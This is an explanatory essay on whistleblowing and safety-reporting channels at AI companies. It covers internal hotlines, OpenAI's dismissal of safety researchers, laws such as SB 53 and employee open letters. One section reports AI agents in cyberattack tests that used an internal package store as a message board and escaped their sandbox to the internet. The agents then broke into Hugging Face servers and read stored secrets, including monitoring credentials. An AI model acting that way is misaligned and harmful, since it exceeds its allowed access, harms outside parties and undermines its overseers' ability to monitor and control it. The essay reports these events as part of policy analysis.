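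Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if the report is about that officer. An employee who thinks Anthropic is ignoring its safety rules therefore complains to the executive in charge of them. He understands the subject and can fix the problem quickly, but he may have to admit his own failure. Employees can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier. AIWI's first assessment of the policy mentions no deadline for a reply.

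Anthropic says in the policy that it considers these internal reports legally protected from retaliation. AIWI was unsure of the legal basis for this. SB 53 could provide one in California, as it would for Lena's report of a broken safety promise, but staff elsewhere would need another.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by committing to ongoing monitoring and to internal and external reviews of whether its system works. AIWI wants both companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how cases end and how often people who report suffer retaliation. A worried employee would learn more from these figures than from any policy, even if the numbers were small.

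### Do internal channels work?

The best evidence comes from ordinary company hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, the firm whose software Anthropic uses. Among publicly traded US companies, those with hotline use one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical gap between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

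So a busy hotline is a good sign, and investors should worry about a company that boasts of receiving no reports. The study cannot show that hotlines caused the difference, because a well-run company probably encourages complaints and gives people fewer reasons to sue. It also offers little evidence about AI safety. A report of theft or harassment usually accuses one person, whom senior managers often have no wish to protect. An employee who says that a model needs more testing is objecting to the senior managers' own decision, and if they agree, they may have to give up a launch.

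Reporting inside the company also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 75% of people in successful cases in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC, but the real ratio could be quite different. Some difference in risk is almost inevitable, since a company can hardly punish someone for a tip it doesn't know about.

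AIWI's collection of cases is closer to the subject but harder to generalise from. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which six involve named people. It worked from public sources, asked the individuals for comments, and did not contact the companies. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI says some change at the company followed in each case. Jack Poulson spent about a month at Google asking for clarification about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it, and Google dropped the project. Shane Jones told Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, then wrote to regulators and the Senate. Microsoft updated some safety features, and he still works there. Lukasz Krupski reported dangers at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and cannot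 find work.

Like the leaked State Department cables, these cases are not representative. They probably leave out warnings that achieved nothing and concerns that a manager dealt with properly. Transformer's writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press, but he would not have met people who succeeded through those channels.

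The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Two OpenAI employees later wrote to their executives about this sort of pressure.

### Two emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that the two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who had seen messages between employees and executives, wrote in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that the two worried OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models while testing them. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come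 out on time. The workers said the company added no security protocols. The full article, which DT Next reprinted, also describes colleagues who raised similar concerns for months and felt that leaders dismissed them or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes any security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He also said that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times printed, he did not dispute that the emails existed. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.)

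One of OpenAI's internal channels apparently gets quick results. It is an email address where staff can complain about "friction", meaning anything that slows their work. Senior leaders read the messages, and NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or the president, Greg Brockman, sometimes steps in personally. Former employees credit the address with a trial scheme that gave staff with long commutes priority for parking. One former team leader hated the address, having received dozens of complaints over the years that each disrupted an already understaffed team. The two employees who wanted more monitoring, by contrast, were asking for something that would add friction.

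Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the isolated computer environments in which researchers test models. OpenAI told Reuters that it now does. NDTV carried the Reuters report as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

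Outsiders also had trouble getting through to OpenAI. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a serious flaw through the company's official bug-reporting programme, but little happened. The report reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers wrote to friends at the company and to its head of security.

### The breach and the missed signals

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. The models worked as agents, meaning that they could run code and take actions by themselves, and they were supposed to have no internet access. To install software they used Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 with this sequence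 of events:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and others began to use the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
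- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access, rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents used passwords and keys they had found online, along with unknown software flaws, to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

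Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by then the agents had also attacked OpenAI and could read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

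OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its shorter summary, adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of the message board that another team had noticed in May. What that team knew did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

The technical report, which came out a month before the Times revealed the two employees' emails, also gives their warnings considerable support. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on staff who used models to write code, rather than on research work such as training and testing. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI built the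 current system knowing what the agents had done and improved one version to catch the behaviour seen in the incident. If the company had installed a monitor in the spring in response to the emails, it might have missed some of that behaviour.

A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but alarms don't help if people ignore them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their models also escaped tests and attacked other systems, so OpenAI executives' disregard of two emails cannot be the whole explanation.

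### Would a duty to answer have helped?

OpenAI's executives replied to the employees and gave a reason, although the Times wrote in its headline that OpenAI ignored them. A rule requiring only a reply would therefore have changed nothing. The employees needed someone who wasn't working on the launch to check whether their warnings were right, before the agents escaped.

OpenAI's policy covered their concern if they wrote after 12 January 2026. They could have taken it to Compliance, though nobody has reported whether they did. Compliance would have asked whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. The executives in charge of the launch could well count as the right people, so the review might have ended there. Compliance would have decided, with no appeal, whether to stop at that point or refer the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which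 doesn't have to meet launch deadlines.

The Times did not say when the employees wrote, so this example assumes 1 April 2026. If OpenAI had applied its misconduct procedure, it would have had to update them by 1 May, more than three weeks before the agents first reached the internet. SB 53 would have required a first update at about the same time and a report to the directors by the end of June, if the law covered these employees and they believed the danger was catastrophic as the law defines it. Neither condition is certain to hold for a complaint about monitoring.

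The same dates show how much the length of a deadline matters. The NRC's quick procedure of 2026 would have produced a decision by the end of April, and its 2023 timetable one in October. Under the European directive, the company would have had until 8 July to give feedback, the day the agents got back on the internet, though the directive probably wouldn't have covered tests of an unreleased model.

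A duty to investigate would also have changed what the company put on record. Under rules like the NRC's, a panel would have looked at the monitoring, and a senior manager would have had to explain in writing why the company was going ahead. A company can easily tell two employees in an email, "We are leaving these tests as they are because of the release date," but would find it much harder to put that in a file that directors and regulators may read. Managers can still reject an objection on the record, as Michael Peck's managers at the NRC did. They gave their reasons in writing, and the reactors kept running.

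In the executives' defense, OpenAI runs these tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and it would know less about its own models if it halted them whenever somebody worried. The company is expected to have more than 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, so it must receive many warnings, most of which presumably come to nothing. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar emails turned out to be wrong, and a warning is more convincing after an accident than before it. But the two employees, as the Times describes their emails, asked for better monitoring, not an end to the tests, and checking their claim would have taken little effort.

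The case against the executives could still weaken as more facts emerge. The Times did not publish the emails, so it is unclear which models and tests they concerned, or whether the employees had in mind anything like agents escaping through a package store. An executive might have asked someone to look into the monitoring without telling the two employees who complained. OpenAI could settle some of this by releasing the exchange with the names removed, as the State Department eventually did for Congress with the Kabul cable.

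Otherwise, outsiders will depend on investigators. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, other states have asked it to preserve documents, and California has sued. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent the company questions to answer by the 24th, including one about a staff member who had told TIME about related incidents there. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, and the company was drafting a voluntary framework for doing so.

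OpenAI's monitors should now notify security and research staff within about 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also writing rules on who may stop a test and how employees should escalate misbehaviour they notice. On 28 September, the day before the Times published its article, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Its leaders acted on these internal warnings two months after the breach, while several states were asking questions.

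These rules would probably have helped the team that saw the message board in May, because it had observed a model misbehaving. The two employees who wrote to executives were instead complaining that the company wasn't watching closely enough to notice misbehaviour. Under the January policy, a complaint like theirs still goes to a review with no deadline. Whether staff use the policy may depend less on its wording than on what happens to colleagues who speak up. In October OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying it had not fired any employees for raising concerns and does not do so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

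## OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 and again in 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who had raised concerns, both times citing their handling of confidential information.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he sent it to members of the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human resources had given him a warning over the memo, and that the company explicitly cited it when it dismissed him. OpenAI also objected that he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for human-level AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive before asking for their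 comments, and that this was normal practice. OpenAI told reporters that the security concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

Outsiders can't settle this because neither the memo nor the document is public. If Aschenbrenner remembers correctly, the memo contributed to his dismissal, which is the link an employee has to show under California's whistleblower law. But in 2024 the law protected only reports of lawbreaking, and poor defences against spies aren't necessarily illegal.

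### A leak inquiry and three personal phones

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked together on AI safety before they joined OpenAI. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. People can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, a property researchers call monitorability. A company could lose this property by building models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

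Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives this sequence for 2026:

1. **Summer.** Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
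2. **August.** Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.
3. **The METR inquiry.** OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. He talked to Greenblatt through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
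4. **1 September.** The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused".
5. **Later in September.** OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked Korbak, Wang and Balesni to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.
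6. **About 1 October.** A week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. All three researchers deny having shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

The following week the three posted an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time. They said that during the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI was still working out its policies for dealing with outsiders. They also said they had no motive to leak the Astra story, because it undermined their own effort to get rival companies to agree on limits.

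Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. It also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express printed. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. They agreed that the industry should commit to preserving monitorability, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They did not say what the breach was or provide the rules for outside contacts that the letter had asked for.

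The three researchers also described what OpenAI had told them when it dismissed them:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason |
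| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same general statement |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

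Both sides agree that the researchers talked to outside safety groups, sometimes on Signal. They disagree about whether the researchers revealed anything confidential, and whether OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was the real one. Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or what happened to the other employees whom the security team interviewed.

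Some evidence supports OpenAI. Balesni's campaign for readable models was known inside the company, and by his own account senior people supported it. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public letter about slowing AI development. If the company was punishing dissent in general, it fired only three of the many employees who had dissented. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried an NPR report, also includes OpenAI's claim that the three broke its policies more than once and that some of the violations were unrelated to the outside evaluators.

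OpenAI's silence about the details is harder to defend. It can't publish a trade secret to prove that somebody leaked it, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. But it could write to the three and describe what they had shared, which would tell them nothing new. Balesni publicly invited the company to do this and predicted that it wouldn't. OpenAI might reply that anything it sent them could be posted on social media the same day.

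Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, also points out that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits companies to work with independent evaluators. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive because the security team had examined the phones before anyone signed the accord.

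### Would the law protect these conversations?

California's two relevant laws, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and SB 53, probably don't protect reports made to Greenblatt or METR. They protect a report only if it goes to a recipient they name, such as a public authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. A lawyer could argue that METR stood in for OpenAI's own investigators because OpenAI had invited it in, but SB 53 refers to another covered employee, and METR's staff don't work for OpenAI.

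Federal law offers even less protection. Neither the trade secret immunity nor the SEC's programme covers talks with a nonprofit researcher. Labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but the three were campaigning about the design of a product. If one of them revealed how a model works, federal trade secret law would favour OpenAI.

The researchers would do better to base a claim on what they said inside the company. Balesni took his proposal to senior people, and Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Managers count as recipients under both California laws, and all three researchers worked on safety, so they could well be covered employees under SB 53. Each would then have to show two things:

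- **Protected content.** The researcher needed reasonable cause to believe that the concern revealed a breach of law or a specific danger of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines narrowly. An argument that unreadable models would make every other safety problem harder to detect is serious, but it is also general. Korbak's complaint would be stronger if he had linked METR's limited access to a particular model that might escape again.
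- **A link to the dismissal.** The concern must have contributed to OpenAI's decision, though it doesn't have to be the only reason.

OpenAI would then have to prove, to SB 53's higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. It would need to show what its rule was, that the researcher knew about it and broke it, and ideally that OpenAI had dismissed others for similar breaches. This would be much harder if the rule was unwritten or the company was still drafting it in August.

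Balesni says that in the exit call OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The remark is the researchers' best evidence that the company punished him for his safety work, but it could also help OpenAI in court. Neither statute protects conversations with such organisations, so OpenAI could argue that it had a lawful reason to dismiss him. He would have to persuade a judge that the company dismissed him for the internal campaign and used the outside contacts as an excuse.

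Korbak would have been much safer taking a qualifying concern to California's Attorney General, because SB 53 would have protected him even if his managers had never heard of the concern. But the Attorney General's office could not have helped him run the technical investigation with METR that was his job.

OpenAI probably had the right to ask for the phones. Section 980 of the Labor Code generally bars employers from asking for employees' personal messages, but allows it when the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The employer may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

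### Deleted messages and unwritten reasons

The disappearing messages weaken both sides' cases. The researchers say the chats contained nothing confidential, but they can't produce the deleted messages to prove it, and a sceptical juror may wonder why they chose that setting. For OpenAI, a missing message is weak evidence of what it contained. Greenblatt can't supply the messages either, because Signal's setting deletes them from both phones.

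Korbak had a good, ordinary reason to delete messages, since anyone discussing a security breach should worry about a stolen phone. The law on destroying evidence applies only if a person can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A dispute became foreseeable when the security team asked for the phones, and anyone who kept automatically deleting messages after that would have been taking a serious risk.

The researchers' messages on OpenAI's chat system still exist unless the company has deleted them, and so should any message that authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI holds these records. The researchers lost access to them when they lost their jobs, and would probably need a lawsuit to obtain them.

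According to KJZZ, Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details. Private employers in California don't have to explain a dismissal in writing. Without a written reason, an employee has nothing definite to rebut, and the company can add reasons later. The letter mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. The company had never raised the rumour with the three, who believe it is based on a mistake.

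The lack of written reasons could also harm OpenAI. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A week later it referred to a larger breach of trust. The two statements are compatible, but a lawyer for the researchers would call the second an afterthought, and a letter dated 1 October giving its reasons would have been the simplest rebuttal.

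The three do have one right to a response by a deadline. Former employees in California can request a copy of their personnel file, which the employer must normally supply within 30 days. The file might not include the investigators' notes, so the three could get their performance reviews and still not learn why they were dismissed.

### The letter from twenty House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said after the first reports that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), Casar and 19 colleagues sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns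 or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had by then paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to the letter, and the lawmakers asked it to stay paused until independent oversight was in place.

No reply to the October letter is publicly known, though OpenAI may have answered privately. It had no legal duty to answer. OpenAI had responded to an earlier letter about security failures, which Casar and dozens of other members of Congress sent on 10 August. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) acknowledged that both companies had provided some information but called it insufficient. The October letter criticized OpenAI's August reply for leaving out the two employees who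 warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Casar could not have known about them until the press reported their emails a month after that reply.

The lawmakers' position will improve soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar would normally still need a committee to issue a subpoena, which could demand the investigation file, including any written finding against the three.

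### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

While the dismissals were in the news, both companies were setting up an approved way for staff to talk to outside safety researchers. Embedded assessors come from independent organisations, work inside an AI company with access to some of its systems and people, and report on what they find. On 12 September, Altman committed OpenAI to giving them access like an employee's.

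Anthropic acted first, in October, when it gave METR staff office space, hardware and access to its internal tools. According to Anthropic's announcement, it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture, where it thought the risk of a leak was too high. This instruction looks like the rule Korbak wanted, because employees can read it before deciding what to say. The exception also shows why his case is difficult, because OpenAI suspected the three of discussing model design.

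On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms are tighter than Anthropic's and differ between organisations.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can't see OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI says they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

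Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes this term and an exception that lets Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

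There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since an employee may be wrong or may be describing a project that the company cancelled months ago. But when an accusation against OpenAI rests on its employees' word, the rule lets the company decide whether the accusation goes into the report. The right to report a refusal offsets this somewhat, because regulators would be interested in a list of things OpenAI would not confirm.

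Transluce began a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says that it takes no payment from OpenAI and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to that committee.

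METR will look at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much about what the assessors see. This criticism is fair, but the four months in these agreements are a real improvement over the earlier visits. After the Hugging Face breach, the investigators from METR and Redwood at first had two days on site and eventually six.

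Suppose Mara, the tester in the invented example, worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo that a model seemed to be running without monitoring. She could do so if OpenAI had approved her as a contact. Otherwise, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter with her, and she would lose any chance of staying anonymous. At Anthropic she could tell METR, since missing monitoring records don't reveal a model's architecture.

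At either company, Mara would be safer talking to the assessors than in a private Signal chat, because she could point to the company's permission. Her disclosure still would not be protected, because assessors are not on California's lists of recipients. Apollo has no duty to investigate her concern or answer her, and the concern may fall outside what Apollo agreed to study. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and insiders are best placed to notice when it doesn't. If her concern meets SB 53's test, Mara should also send it to the Attorney General to be sure of legal protection.

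In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised and was interpreting the scope of the work as only one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer and that talks were still under way, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Transluce has promised to publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined.

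## Open letters, essays and public resignations by AI employees

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 posted their open letter after their dismissal. Other AI employees have gone public while still employed, or have resigned and explained why. No one was obliged to answer them, but several got a reply within days, sooner than most formal procedures would have provided one. It is harder to establish what the replies changed, because the companies were facing pressure from several sources.

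### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) appeared on 4 June, less than three weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Thirteen people signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

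The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks by contract, or punish it by withholding equity that people have earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
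3. It will let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signers accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. William Saunders, one of the signers, described in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* how this might work. A company would have 30 days to say how it will address a concern. If it didn't reply, the employee could talk to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. The European directive uses the same idea but sets much longer waits.

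Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who said the letter had damaged trust in safety teams, objected most strongly to its request for freedom to publish confidential material. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said he thought the policy would let safety staff disclose whatever they personally judged necessary, and that leaks from AI labs could themselves be dangerous. He would have accepted a letter that asked only for freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if the researchers might attack a launch afterwards.

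Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing internal objections, and Achiam was worried about publication. Jacob Hilton, another signer, answered more directly that the public can't tell whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and that an employee who sees it break one can complain only to the company.

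Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. In his view, someone who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, which is a lot to ask of one person. But the fourth principle does have a weakness, because the person who wants to publish also decides whether the other processes have "failed". Saunders's 30-day limit solves this when the company doesn't answer, but not when it gives a bad answer.

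OpenAI responded on the day of the letter with a statement that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It also mentioned its anonymous hotline, which was about two months old. Google declined to comment. Since then, companies and legislators have adopted parts of the list:

| Principle | Companies | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism | OpenAI dropped its standard clause in May 2024; Anthropic began removing similar terms on 1 June | SB 53 stops large and small frontier developers from blocking certain reports to officials, but allows bans on other criticism |
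| Anonymous process | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports inside the company | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal process at the largest developers, with reports to directors |
| Open criticism | Practice varies; OpenAI still treats leaks to the press as misconduct | No general right for private employees |
| No retaliation for publishing as a last resort | No major developer has adopted it | The EU directive, which is older than the letter, protects some publication; US law has no equivalent for AI company staff |

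OpenAI and Anthropic had both started changing their exit agreements before the letter appeared, so those changes can't be credited to it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists SB 53 among the laws that the wider case influenced. The case may well have helped, but SB 53 also descended from SB 1047, which California's legislature was considering months before the letter. Company policies remain uneven. AIWI reports that the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic full marks for stating that its contracts cannot prevent safety whistleblowing, while OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

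### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI, resigned on 9 February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days later she explained why in The New York Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she did not object to advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles. She feared that the company would loosen those principles once it depended on the revenue, as she believed Facebook had done with its privacy promises.

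Hitzig proposed three remedies. Businesses that use AI for high-value work could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding power over how OpenAI uses people's conversations to target ads. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative with a duty to users could control the data. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted any of them.

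Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left on the same day as Hitzig. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) observed that he lamented but did not accuse. The letter made no accusation or demand, so Anthropic had little to answer or change.

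### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an early estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Fortune reported that the signers included Anthropic's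 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within a day. Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, which makes the quick endorsements less surprising. The petition was hardly dissent, since employees and executives were jointly asking the government to solve a problem that each company said it couldn't solve alone. The companies' reasoning was that any one of them that slowed down by itself would fall behind.

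The government has been much less receptive. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, thought the petition's wording was too soft. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people who saw no need to slow down yet could still sign. I think Mowshowitz is right that vague wording helps collect signatures, but it also means a legislator who reads the petition can't tell how many of the signers would want to slow down now.

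### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

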